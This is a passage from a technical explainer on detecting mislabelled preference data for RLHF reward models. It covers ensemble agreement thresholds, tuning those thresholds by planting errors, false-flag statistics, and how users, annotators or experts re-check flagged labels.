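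The last row comes from a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars. Kazantzidis and colleagues gave each hazard its own weight, and in one setting the weights for grass and potholes were 1 and 0.98. If a user mistakes one for the other, the label changes by only 0.02. Catching this error would require a distance limit below 0.02, and ordinary prediction errors would then trigger many false flags. An ensemble that checks only the final number is therefore a poor way to verify the reason behind it.

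The overlooked hazard in the third row is a more encouraging case. The user chose the right clip, so a check on the choice alone would find nothing wrong. The graded check can flag the answer because the models' preference for that clip is stronger than the user's. For the same reason, an ensemble that is overconfident about mild preferences will flag correct answers.

The spread limit matters most for ties. Suppose the user calls two clips equal, while two models give the first clip a 95% chance of being preferred and two give it 5%. The average prediction is exactly 0.5, which matches the label, and only the spread of 0.45 shows that no model predicted a tie. The maximum possible spread is highest when the mean is 0.5, so a strict limit on the distance between the mean and the label can make the spread limit redundant for labels of 0 or 1, but never for ties.

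These mistakes do far more damage when the pair includes an unsafe clip. The team randomly changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which the car stayed on the road in both clips. The system trained on graded labels lost some of its score but still kept the car almost entirely off the grass, while the versions trained on plain preferences did much worse. For pairs with an unsafe clip, the graded system was somewhat robust when up to 10% of the answers were wrong, but it failed beyond 15%. A complete reversal of a safety answer is also the easiest mistake to catch, because it moves the label by the full distance of 1.

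A second annotator's answers suggest roughly how many honest differences a strict check might flag. Both annotators saw the same 600 pairs, and both skipped 172 of them. Where both answered, they disagreed on 6 of 293 pairs with an unsafe clip (2%) and 22 of 97 pairs with two safe clips (23%). The 6 disagreements came from oversights and debatable cases, while the other 22 were all debatable. Debatable clips included narrow turns, zigzags and driving close to the grass.

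The car trained on the second annotator's answers also stayed off the grass completely, and its score was not significantly different. So in this task, asking users to reconsider every debatable choice between two safe clips would probably take up their time for little benefit. A looser distance limit, say 0.3, would still catch reversed answers of either kind when the predictions are accurate. But it would miss the overlooked hazards, which are safety mistakes.

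### What low, middling and high means contain

The driving experiments are too small to show what a mean threshold does to a large dataset. The ten-model study in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* is more informative. It defines preference strength as the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's score. The researchers ranked the training labels in HH-RLHF by their average strength over the ten models, divided them into ten equal groups, and trained a reward model from scratch on each group.

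| Labels, ranked from lowest mean to highest | Mean preference strength | Accuracy of a model trained only on these labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | below 0 | worse than guessing |
| Next 20% | around 0 | about 50% |
| Remaining 60% | above 0 | clearly better than guessing |

A reward model that learned nothing would be right about half the time. The models trained on the lowest 20% did worse than that, so they had learned to prefer the replies that the validation labels reject. When the researchers reversed the labels in those two groups and trained again, accuracy on the validation set improved substantially. The replies were useful training data, but the problem was which one the label marked as preferred.

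A mean preference strength of zero corresponds roughly to a mean agreement of 0.5. A threshold at 0.5 would therefore catch the group that did the most harm, and a slightly higher one would start to catch the group from which the models learned nothing. There is less to gain from re-checking the second group, because a second answer on a close call may be no more reliable than the first. These labels can still do harm, though. When Wu reversed labels within a full dataset, the reversals on the closest pairs changed the reward model's choices the most.

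The improvement after reversal doesn't prove that the annotators made mistakes. The ranking selects labels that contradict what the models learned from the rest of the dataset. If a minority of annotators consistently preferred shorter replies, for example, their labels would also rank near the bottom, and reversing them would improve accuracy on a validation set that reflects the majority's taste. Automatic reversal would also make some correct labels wrong. Among the 500 validation labels with the lowest means, GPT-4 agreed with the original annotator 16.4% of the time, so if GPT-4 is right, reversing all 500 would introduce an error in about one label in six. This is a good reason to flag such labels for review before changing them.

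Training only on the 10% of labels with the highest means did not produce the best reward model. The training loss quickly fell to almost zero, which the study attributes to the model learning superficial patterns that make these pairs easy. A developer who raises $t$ and then trains only on the accepted labels could end up with a clean dataset that contains only very easy comparisons. Flagged labels therefore need to return to the dataset after re-checking, or the reward model will train on too few difficult cases.

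The groups in this experiment differ by mean, so the experiment supports a mean threshold but provides no direct evidence for a spread limit. It also supports scoring labels one by one. The researchers tried traditional methods for learning from noisy labels and found them poorly suited to preferences, because those methods typically assume that errors are equally likely on every example.

### Older filters of the same kind

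Researchers used groups of models to find wrong labels long before RLHF. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999), Brodley and Friedl trained several kinds of classifier on part of a dataset and had them vote on the labels in the rest. Their majority filter removed a label if more than half of the classifiers contradicted it, and their consensus filter removed it only if all of them did. The majority filter caught more bad labels but also threw away more good ones, so they recommended the consensus filter when data is scarce. Either filter would flag only B among the four example labels. C would survive with two votes against it, and D would survive because a vote ignores how narrow the preference is.

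*Dataset Cartography* (2020), by Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, introduced the pairing of a mean with a standard deviation in much the form used here. It tracks the probability that a single classifier gives to each example's recorded label after each pass over the training data. Examples with a high mean and a low spread are easy to learn. Those with a low mean and a low spread are hard to learn and often have wrong labels. Examples with a high spread are ambiguous, and training on them gave the best results on unfamiliar data. This is another reason to re-check high-spread labels instead of deleting them, although spread over training passes is not the same as spread over separately trained models.

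The acceptance rule closely resembles one from semi-supervised learning, where a model labels new examples and then trains on its own answers. *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling* (Rizve, Duarte and colleagues, 2021) accepts such an answer only if the model's confidence is above one threshold and its uncertainty is below another. The paper estimates uncertainty by running the model repeatedly with different parts randomly switched off. A model's own answer is always the one it favours, so this check has no equivalent of label B, which a person gave and the models reject.

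### When the developer chooses queries for disagreement

A spread limit treats disagreement between reward models as a warning sign, which can clash with a common way of collecting preference labels. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues generated many candidate pairs of clips, had each reward model in an ensemble predict the user's choice, and asked the user about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They chose these pairs because an answer teaches the models little if they already agree on it.

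Suppose a developer has 10,000 candidate pairs, of which 1,000 have a spread above 0.2, and can pay for 500 labels. If the developer picks pairs at random, about 50 of the labeled pairs will exceed a spread limit of 0.2. If the developer picks the 500 pairs with the most disagreement, all of them will exceed it. Labeling more carefully doesn't change these counts, because a pair's spread is the same whichever clip the user chooses.

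Removing the spread limit may not solve the problem. A label with a spread of 0.4 can't have a mean above 0.8, so a mean threshold of 0.9 would flag it anyway.

One argument for accepting all these flags is that the models are most uncertain about the pairs on which they disagree, so few other labels would counteract a wrong one there. A second label could therefore be more useful for these pairs than for familiar ones. But if every query needs two labels, the same labeling effort covers only half as many queries, which reduces the effort saved by choosing informative ones.

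Alternatively, the developer can postpone the check until they have collected a batch of labels, then retrain the ensemble by cross-fitting, so that models trained on part of the batch score the rest. If the new labels settle how to judge an unfamiliar grip, for example, the models' scores should differ less on the held-out pairs that show it. The spread limit would then flag mainly the pairs that are still unresolved. This requires several similar pairs in each batch, and the developer can no longer ask the user again while they remember the clips well.

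Random selection avoids the clash, and it may reduce performance less than one would expect. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing queries by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. Kazantzidis and colleagues considered other ways of choosing pairs for the driving system, but saw no significant advantage in early trials and kept to random sampling.

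## Setting the thresholds with deliberately corrupted answers

The thresholds of 0.6 for the mean and 0.2 for the spread are illustrations. To choose thresholds for real labels, a developer needs to know how many wrong labels each setting would catch and how many correct ones it would flag. The developer can measure both by taking answers known to be right, reversing some of them, and counting how many reversed and unreversed answers the check flags. Ordinary preference data can't be used for this because nobody knows which labels are wrong.

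### Planting errors and sweeping the thresholds

The procedure has six steps.

1. Set aside several hundred answers that careful annotators have confirmed, and keep them out of the ensemble's training data. Split them into a tuning set and a confirmation set, keeping pairs that share a prompt or clip together.
2. Reverse a known share of the tuning answers, picked at random, and record which ones.
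3. Score every answer with the ensemble and compute its mean agreement and spread.
4. Try many combinations of thresholds, for example means from 0.50 to 0.95 and spreads from 0.05 to 0.40, both in steps of 0.05. For each of these 80 combinations, record the detection rate (the share of reversed answers that the check flags) and the false-flag rate (the share of untouched answers that it flags).
5. Choose the combination with the lowest expected cost.
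6. Measure both rates once more on the confirmation set, and report those.

For plain preferences, the ensemble has to score each answer only once, because the mean and spread of the reversed answer follow from those of the original. The developer can therefore count every trusted answer twice, once as given and once reversed, and the share of reversed answers then doesn't affect either rate. The share does matter if the ensemble trains on the same dataset that it checks, as in cross-fitting, because wrong labels also change the models' predictions. The developer then has to reverse the labels before training.

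Mistakes among the trusted answers distort the test. When the developer reverses a trusted answer that was wrong, the test counts the resulting correct label as an injected error. Suppose a check catches 95% of errors and flags 10% of correct labels, but 5% of the trusted answers are wrong. If those mistakes are as easy to catch as the injected ones, the measured detection rate will be about 91% and the measured false-flag rate about 14%.

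Researchers planted errors in image datasets before anyone did so with preference labels. In *Identifying Mislabeled Data Using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) scored each training image by how strongly the network favoured its recorded class over the best alternative, averaged over training. To find a cut-off, they moved a random subset of the images into a made-up extra class. These "threshold samples" were all mislabelled, so an ordinary image that scored no better than most of them was probably mislabelled too. A preference label has only two possible values, so the nearest equivalent is to reverse a random subset of the labels.

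### The test in the car-racing study

Kazantzidis and colleagues set the thresholds for their driving system roughly as follows. They trained an ensemble on answers they knew to be correct, corrupted some of the other answers, and looked for limits that caught doubtful answers without making the user recheck answers constantly. Values between 0.01 and 0.1 worked both for the spread of the predictions and for the distance between their average and the label. Much looser limits were enough to catch clear oversights.

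The test was preliminary. The team doesn't report a detection rate, a false-flag rate or how many answers they corrupted, and they give a wide range for the distance limit, from 0.01 to 0.1. For a plain label, a limit of 0.1 means a mean threshold of 0.9, and a limit of 0.01 means 0.99. For a mild preference labeled 0.75, a limit of 0.1 accepts predictions from 0.65 to 0.85, but a limit of 0.01 accepts only 0.74 to 0.76. Few reward models are that precise; *RewardUQ* found average calibration gaps of up to 0.10.

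One possible explanation is that the corrupted answers closely resembled the training answers. The user recorded ten drives of 1,000 time steps each, or 10,000 steps in total. The 500 answers used to train the best model compared 1,000 clips of 20 steps, or 20,000 steps in total, so each recorded step appeared in two clips on average. An ensemble can be very precise about clips that overlap with its training data but much less precise about a new drive. The researchers expect the right range to vary with the accuracy of the models, the task and how much consistency the developer wants.

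### How many flags are right

Suppose 8% of a dataset's 1,000 labels are wrong, and the check has a detection rate of 75% and a false-flag rate of 10%. It flags 60 of the 80 wrong labels and 92 of the 920 correct ones, so only 39% of the 152 flagged labels are wrong. The other 20 wrong labels remain among the 848 accepted ones.

The same check gives very different results when wrong labels are rarer or more common.

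| Wrong labels in 1,000 | Wrong labels caught | Correct labels flagged | Share of flags that are right | Errors among accepted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 98 | 13% | 5 of 887 (0.6%) |
| 80 | 60 | 92 | 39% | 20 of 848 (2.4%) |
| 300 | 225 | 70 | 76% | 75 of 705 (10.6%) |

If $w$ is the share of wrong labels, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-flag rate, the share of flags that are right is

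$$\frac{wD}{wD + (1-w)F}$$

This is why a developer shouldn't quote the share of correct flags from the injection test. If the developer reverses 30% of the tuning answers, about three quarters of the flags will be right, but most flags on the real dataset may still be false alarms. The detection and false-flag rates don't depend on $w$ in this way, so the developer can measure them in the test and then put a realistic $w$ into the formula.

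The real share of wrong labels is usually unknown, but the number of flags gives a rough estimate. The check flags a share $wD + (1-w)F$ of all labels, so

$$w = \frac{\text{share flagged} - F}{D - F}$$

With 15.2% of labels flagged, this gives $(0.152 - 0.10)/(0.75 - 0.10)$, or 8%. The estimate is sensitive to the false-flag rate. If the true rate were 12% instead of 10%, the same number of flags would imply that only 5% of the labels are wrong. The estimate also assumes that the check catches real errors as often as planted ones.

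### Weighing missed errors against false flags

Suppose stricter thresholds raise the detection rate from 75% to 90% and the false-flag rate from 10% to 25%. With 80 wrong labels in 1,000, the check flags 302 labels instead of 152 and misses 8 errors instead of 20. That is 150 more re-checks to catch 12 more errors, or 12.5 re-checks per additional error. Liu and colleagues estimate that a careful annotation costs $0.10 to $0.70, so each additional error costs about $1.25 to $8.75 to find, even if every re-check gives the right answer. With 300 wrong labels in 1,000, the same change catches 45 more errors for the same 150 re-checks, or about 3.3 re-checks per additional error.

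Some missed errors also do more harm than others. In the driving system, wrong answers about pairs with an unsafe clip did by far the most damage. A developer of such a system should record detection rates separately for those pairs and for pairs of safe clips, and weight missed safety errors much more heavily.

When these costs are hard to estimate, the developer can limit the false-flag rate and choose the thresholds that catch the most errors within that limit, an approach statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson principle. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) use it in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* to screen AI-written mathematical proofs before experts read them. They cap the share of valid proofs that the screen rejects, and then reject as many invalid ones as possible. They avoid plain accuracy because valid proofs are rare in hard problems, so a screen that rejected everything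 would be very accurate. Accuracy is also misleading for preference labels, because when 8% are wrong, a check that accepts every label is 92% accurate. The cap can be looser for labels than for proofs, because a false flag leads only to a re-check, while a false rejection may lose a valid proof.

As Nie and colleagues point out, moving a threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. In their tests, asking the same language model to judge a proof more times helped at first, but the gains levelled off. With false rejections capped at 5%, repeated voting by one model rejected 38% of the invalid solutions to a set of competition problems. A method that used the same model to search for specific errors and then check each one rejected 70%. If no combination of thresholds gives acceptable error rates, the developer probably needs better reward models rather than a finer sweep of thresholds.

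### Random reversals are the easy case

Planting errors at random makes a check look better than it is. With a mean threshold above 0.5, at most one of the two answers to a pair can pass, so the share of correct answers that pass and the share of reversed answers that pass add up to at most 100%:

$$(1-F) + (1-D) \le 1, \quad\text{so}\quad D \ge 1-F$$

If the mean threshold is above 0.5, a check that flags 10% of the trusted answers catches at least 90% of random reversals, whatever the ensemble and the spread limit. The 75% detection rate in the earlier example is then possible only if the real errors are harder to catch than random reversals.

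Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* what the Bradley–Terry model assumes about annotators. Each reply has a true value, each annotator misjudges it by some amount, and the annotator picks the reply that seems better. If the difference between the two misjudgements follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. The chance of picking the worse reply then falls as the difference in true value grows, from 45% at a difference of 0.2 to 27% at 1 and 5% at 3.

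To see how this affects the test, suppose 800 of the 1,000 pairs are clear, 200 are close, and the ensemble treats them as follows.

| Pairs | Check would accept only the right answer | Check would accept neither answer | Check would accept only the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 clear | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| 200 close | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Random reversals fall mostly on clear pairs, so the test gives a detection rate of 94%. If the 80 real errors are all on close pairs, the check catches only 60 of them, or 75%. It also flags 32 correct labels on clear pairs and 60 on close ones, for the same total of 152 flags as before. A developer who relied on random reversals would expect to miss about 5 errors but would miss 20.

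To address this, the developer can plant more errors on close pairs, but shouldn't use the ensemble to decide which pairs are close. If the developer picks pairs with an ensemble mean between 0.4 and 0.6, a threshold of 0.6 flags almost all of them whether or not their answers were corrupted, and the detection rate is close to 100% because of how the pairs were chosen. Annotators' ratings of how much better one option is would be a more independent way to choose them.

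### Scripted teachers and systematic errors

In simulated tasks, a developer can program annotators with specific faults. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, has six scripted teachers that compare clips using the task's true reward.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always chooses the clip with the higher total reward |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, on any pair |
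| Stoc | Chooses with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their rewards are similar |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Myopic | Gives each time step 10% less weight than the one after it |

The benchmark covers two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Lee and colleagues trained agents on them with two algorithms. Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Equal and Skip but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On the harder walking task, Equal and Skip were more useful than Oracle. These experiments measure how well agents learn and don't test a label check, but the same scripts could supply errors for testing one. Mistake would reverse labels at random, Stoc would produce errors that depend on difficulty, and Equal would test whether the check handles ties.

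The Myopic teacher's errors are the hardest for a check to catch. In a clip of 20 steps, Myopic gives the first step only about 14% of the weight of the last. If the robot arm spills some water at the start of a clip and then sets the cup down neatly, Myopic may prefer that clip to one with no spill and a slightly clumsy finish, and it would give the same answer every time. If the ensemble were trained on labels from annotators with the same bias, all the models would learn to discount early spills too, and they would agree with the wrong label, with a high mean and a small spread.

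Testing with random reversals doesn't show that the check can miss systematic errors. A randomly reversed label contradicts the pattern that the models learned, so the check usually catches it, but a systematic error fits that pattern. Sweeping the thresholds over random reversals therefore favours settings that catch isolated contradictions. The measured detection rate may be above 90% even if the check misses nearly every error that comes from a shared habit.

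Kazantzidis and colleagues, in their grid-crossing study, similarly distinguish random mistakes from consistent biases that come from habit or limited understanding. The assumptions that Sun and colleagues describe also leave little room for such biases. They allow every annotator to misjudge replies but treat the errors as independent from one pair to the next, which would not hold for an annotator who always overrates long replies.

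A better test uses errors that people really made. The developer can also collect ordinary, quick labels for the trusted pairs and count each one that differs from the carefully confirmed label as a natural error. With 1,000 pairs and 8% of the quick labels wrong, this gives about 80 errors, enough to measure a detection rate of 75% with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The careful annotators must not share the habit that caused the errors, because a mistake made in both sets of labels doesn't show up as a difference.

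### Why reward-model accuracy is a poor test

Wrong labels barely change a reward model's accuracy, so its accuracy after cleaning is a poor guide for choosing the thresholds.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public preference datasets, reversing a growing share of the labels. They concluded that performance was unaffected until 30 to 40% of the labels were wrong. That conclusion is generous, because with 30% reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. A model whose best accuracy is 70% and which keeps 79% of it is right only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

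Wu's reversal experiments show the same pattern on 8,552 test comparisons from HH-RLHF. The table gives the results for the smaller reward model.

| Labels reversed at random | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs on which the preferred reply changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Many of the changed preferences cancel out, because some go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. When Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the difference between the scores of preferred and rejected replies also nearly disappeared, but reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Close pairs are therefore important for testing a check, although the experiment probably exaggerates the damage that real close calls do, because it reversed every label in the group. People who can't tell two replies apart would still be right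 about half the time.

A simple calculation explains why accuracy holds up. If a share $p$ of the training labels is reversed at random, a model with plenty of data should learn the likelihood

$$\ell' = (1-p)\,\ell + p\,(1-\ell)$$

instead of the original $\ell$. A likelihood of 0.95 falls to 0.86 when 10% of the labels are wrong and to 0.68 when 30% are. As long as $p$ is below one half, it stays on the same side of 0.5, so the model still picks the same reply and its accuracy doesn't change. In practice data is limited and accuracy does fall somewhat. Shen and colleagues found the same drift in their reward models, whose probabilities moved towards 0.5 as they reversed more labels.

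Because of this drift, thresholds tuned with an ensemble trained on clean labels may be far too strict for one trained on noisy labels. With 30% of the training labels reversed at random, even a likelihood of 1 would fall to 0.7, so a mean threshold of 0.9 would flag nearly every label while the reward models still looked fairly accurate. Checking calibration can't replace an injection test, because calibration can improve when the labels get worse. On one dataset, reversing 30% of the labels cut the average calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, apparently because the original model had been overconfident.

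Accuracy is also too imprecise to compare two checks. If the wrong labels in a dataset lower accuracy by 0.9 points, as the 10% reversal did, removing three quarters of them might recover about 0.7 points and removing one quarter about 0.2. On a test set of 8,552 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 67% is about 0.5 points, so a good check and a bad one could easily look the same. The worse check may even score higher if the test labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, because a model trained on corrected labels would then disagree with the test set more often.

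One of the more sensitive measures Wu found was a statistical test that compared a model's individual predictions with those of a model trained on the unreversed labels. It detected the 10% reversal in 64% of comparisons and reversals of 20% or more every time. But it needs a clean reference model, which a developer with a doubtful dataset doesn't have. A reward model's own scores don't reveal the corruption. When Wu used the models to pick the best of up to 64 replies, even the model trained with half its labels reversed scored its picks higher as the number of candidates grew. According to the model trained on the original labels, those picks were no better than random ones.

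That experiment also suggests how noisy labels could make an ensemble's agreement misleading. With half the labels reversed, the scores still correlated with the length of the replies, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Several models trained on very noisy data might all rely on length and so agree with one another, which would keep the spread small.

### Confirming the thresholds on fresh answers

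Thresholds usually look better on the answers used to choose them than on new ones. Suppose ten quite different settings all have a true detection rate of 75%, and the developer measures each on its own sample of 50 errors. Chance alone moves each measurement by about 6 percentage points, so the highest of the ten measured rates will be about 84% on average. In a real sweep, all the settings share the same answers and many flag nearly the same labels, so the effect is smaller, but the highest measured rate still tends to be too high. The confirmation set should therefore play no part in choosing the thresholds.

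The same problem affects a limit on false flags. If the developer picks a cut-off that flags exactly 10% of the correct tuning answers, the true rate on new answers will be above 10% about half the time. Very strict limits are less stable because they depend on a few extreme cases. When Nie and colleagues allowed no false rejections on a set of research-level problems, one version of their method rejected 34% of the invalid solutions on average, with a standard deviation of 25 points across resampled trials. With a 10% limit, it rejected 65%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. They applied these limits to the rates measured on the benchmark itself and largely set aside the problem of fixing a threshold in advance.

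A method based on order statistics, the values in a sample sorted by size, solves that problem for the false-flag rate. Tong, Feng and Li (2018) describe it in *Neyman-Pearson Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics*. It needs one suspicion score per label, so the developer first has to combine the mean and the spread. For thresholds $t$ and $s$ from the tuning set, a suitable score is the larger of

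$$\frac{1-\bar{\ell}}{1-t} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sigma}{s}$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the label's mean agreement and $\sigma$ its spread. A score above 1 means that the label fails at least one of the original thresholds. With $t = 0.6$ and $s = 0.2$, label A from the earlier example scores 0.25 and label C scores 1.6.

The developer then computes this score for $n$ fresh answers known to be correct, sorts them, and places a new cut-off so that only $k$ of them lie above it. The chance that the true false-flag rate is higher than a limit $\alpha$ is at most

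$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, \alpha^j (1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

If the check flagged exactly a share $\alpha$ of all correct labels, this would be the chance that a sample of $n$ correct labels contained $k$ or fewer flagged ones. The developer picks the largest $k$ that keeps this chance below a chosen level, such as 5%.

With 200 correct answers and a limit of 10%, the largest allowed $k$ is 12, which gives a risk of 3.2%. Flagging 13 would raise the risk to 5.7%. To be 95% sure that the true rate is no more than 10%, the developer can therefore let the check flag at most 6% of the sample. With 1,000 correct answers, it can flag about 8.4%. With fewer than 29, no cut-off inside the sample gives that assurance.

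The bound holds only if the correct answers in the sample resemble the correct labels in the data to be checked. Confirmed answers often come from clear pairs, because annotators agree on those more easily, and a cut-off set on clear pairs will flag far more than 10% of the correct labels on close pairs. The developer should therefore pick the pairs for the trusted set at random from the data to be checked, and keep the difficult ones even when they take several annotators to settle.

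## Re-checking a flagged label

In the running example, the check flags 152 of 1,000 labels, of which 60 are wrong and 92 are correct. Suppose someone answers all 152 comparisons again, 95% of the new answers are right, and the developer replaces the old labels with them. This corrects 57 of the wrong labels and introduces about 5 new errors. The dataset then has about 28 errors instead of 80: 20 that the check missed, 3 that are still wrong after the re-check, and the 5 new ones.

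### How accurate a re-check has to be

If a re-check has the same accuracy $a$ on wrong and correct labels, the number of errors left in the dataset is

$$20 + 152(1-a)$$

The dataset started with 80 errors, so re-checking helps only if $152(1-a)$ is less than 60. That requires an accuracy above 92/152, or 60.5%.

| Accuracy of the re-check | Wrong labels repaired | Correct labels spoiled | Errors left in 1,000 labels |
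|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57 | 5 | 28 |
| 80% | 48 | 18 | 50 |
| 70% | 42 | 28 | 66 |
| 60.5% | 36 | 36 | 80 |
| 55% | 33 | 41 | 88 |

The break-even accuracy equals the share of flags that are false alarms. If only 20 labels in 1,000 are wrong, 87% of the flags are false alarms, and a re-check that is right 85% of the time adds errors. If 300 are wrong, the break-even accuracy is 24%, so even a re-check that is right half the time would reduce errors.

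A re-checker's accuracy matters only on flagged labels, which are usually harder to judge than the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI fact-checker judge 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI was right on 87.7% of them and the people's majority vote on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5% and the people's to 71.3%. If those rates applied to the 152 flagged labels, re-checking by people would leave about 64 errors, and re-checking by the AI would not help.

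Different re-checkers also repair different errors.

| Re-checker | Main cost | Errors it can repair | Errors it tends to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same user | Up to a minute of their time per label | Slips | Habits and gaps in knowledge |
| Another annotator | A second wage | Slips and one person's habits | Mistakes that most annotators make |
| An expert | A higher wage and often a wait | Errors from missing knowledge | Biases common in the profession |
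| A strong AI judge | Computing time | Errors about facts, code or mathematics | Misjudgements of personal taste |

### Asking the same user again

Only the user knows which clip they meant to choose, so it makes sense to ask them whether a flagged label was a slip. Asking is also fairly cheap. At $14 an hour, the rate for participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a one-minute re-check costs about 23 cents, or about $35 for all 152 labels.

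The participants in that study compared chatbot replies to questions they had asked in the past. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers, and chose the same reply 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when their first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight. Some of the changed answers may have been ties.

If every comparison had a right answer and a person's two attempts were independent, 68% agreement would mean that each attempt was right about 80% of the time. A re-check with that accuracy would leave about 50 errors in the example. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a user who tends to overlook puddles at the edge of the table will probably overlook them again.

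The way a developer asks someone to re-check a label may matter as much as who is asked. Wu tested this with a choice-blindness experiment, which measures whether people notice when their choice has been swapped for another. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After some comparisons, a new page showed them the reply they had chosen and asked them to justify it. After four of the 20, the page instead showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that presented it as their choice. The page had no A or B label and didn't show the other reply.

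Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had chosen a reply that explained how Lucifer's name relates to the planet Venus. When the page then showed them the other reply, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu also checked which reply each justification described. In 21% of the swaps, it described the reply on the page, in 35.5% it was too vague to match either reply, and in 34.5% it described the reply the person had originally chosen. Some people apparently remembered their choice without noticing the swap or objecting to it.

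A slip, like a swap, leaves a recorded answer that differs from the one the person intended. If a developer asks users to confirm their recorded answers, many may defend answers they never meant to give. Confirmation would repair about 5 of the 60 wrong labels at the detection rate in this experiment, even if all 60 were slips. Asking for a justification might make things worse. Wu cites earlier research in which people chose between faces and the swapped choices carried over into their later ones.

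The justification page showed only one reply, so the experiment doesn't show that people repeat slips when they see both options again. It does suggest that a re-check should be a fresh comparison. The developer can show both clips again, switch their positions and hide the earlier answer. Waiting a few days also makes it harder for the user to repeat the answer from memory, but it delays training.

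### Telling the user that the models disagree

A warning such as "the models prefer clip B" could help users notice a hazard they had overlooked, but it could also persuade them to change a correct answer. If users reversed their answer after every warning, they would correct all 60 flagged labels that were wrong but also reverse the 92 that were right, raising the total number of errors from 80 to 112.

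Annotators re-checking a flagged label are likely to defer to the flag to some extent. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers' answers on a deliberately ambiguous task shifted towards the AI's suggestions. People also deferred on an objective task in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where annotators with a more favourable view of AI left more incorrect AI-generated annotations of emissions tables uncorrected. Google DeepMind warns in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

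Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of AI assistance on the fact-checking task, particularly on the sentences where the AI had low confidence. When raters saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when raters had that help on the low-confidence sentences and the AI rated the rest, compared with 89.3% when the raters worked unaided. As raters gained practice, though, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading forms of help became harmful.

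For a pair of robot clips, neutral evidence might be a slow replay of both clips from a second camera angle. This gives the user more information without hinting at which clip the reward models score higher.

If users know that the software re-checks only doubtful answers, a request to look again hints that their answer was doubtful. The developer can mix in some accepted labels so that a request doesn't reveal that an answer was flagged. If users also change 15% of the accepted answers they re-check, many of their changes to flagged answers are probably noise.

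The developer can still tell users about the disagreement after they give a second answer. Jain and colleagues cite studies in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide before seeing it. By storing users' answers from before and after the disclosure, the developer can measure how often it changes their minds and whether it improves their accuracy on trusted pairs.

### Asking another annotator or an expert

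A second annotator is unlikely to press the wrong button on the same pair, and may not share the first annotator's habits. But two people could also disagree because they want different things. For example, most disagreements between the two driving annotators were over debatable pairs.

People giving a second opinion also often choose a tie where the first person had a preference. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas gave exactly the same answer 44.0% of the time and chose opposite sides only 10% of the time. If a re-check form didn't offer a tie, many of these people would have to pick a side, and the developer might mistake their choice for a correction.

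Agreement is higher when annotators follow a detailed scoring guide. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a collection of 1,331 comparisons of legal answers, reports about 80% agreement in a blind second check of 5% of the pairs. If disagreements came only from independent mistakes, each person would be right about 89% of the time.

Adding more raters improves accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent. If five people each had a 75.1% chance of being right, independently, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. The raters recruited by Jain and colleagues had an average accuracy of 75.1%, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, but the majority vote was right only 80.6% of the time. Many raters apparently got the same sentences wrong. Raters may also make the same mistakes on flagged labels, because the check selects for difficult cases.

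*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) had three to five annotators compare each pair of chatbot replies on a scale from −3 to 3. The developers averaged the three most similar answers and excluded the pair if even those were far apart. For example, they would exclude a pair with answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3, because no three of those are close together. They also excluded pairs whose average was near zero. This avoids guessing which reply is better, but it removes many pairs on which people really disagree.

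Experts are most useful when the original annotators lacked knowledge. For example, an engineer may see that a robot's grip will damage its motor, while a crowdworker sees only that the cup stayed upright. Experts are less useful for matters of taste, and Jha's screened experts often disagreed with one another.

How someone read the two replies may help a developer decide who should re-check a flagged label. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded annotators' reading and found that long paths that looped back and forth were associated with disagreement between annotators. It also suggests treating abnormally fast reading as a sign of poor quality. A developer could therefore send a flagged label back to the same user if it took two seconds, and to somebody else if it followed several minutes of re-reading.

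### Sending uncertain pairs to an AI judge

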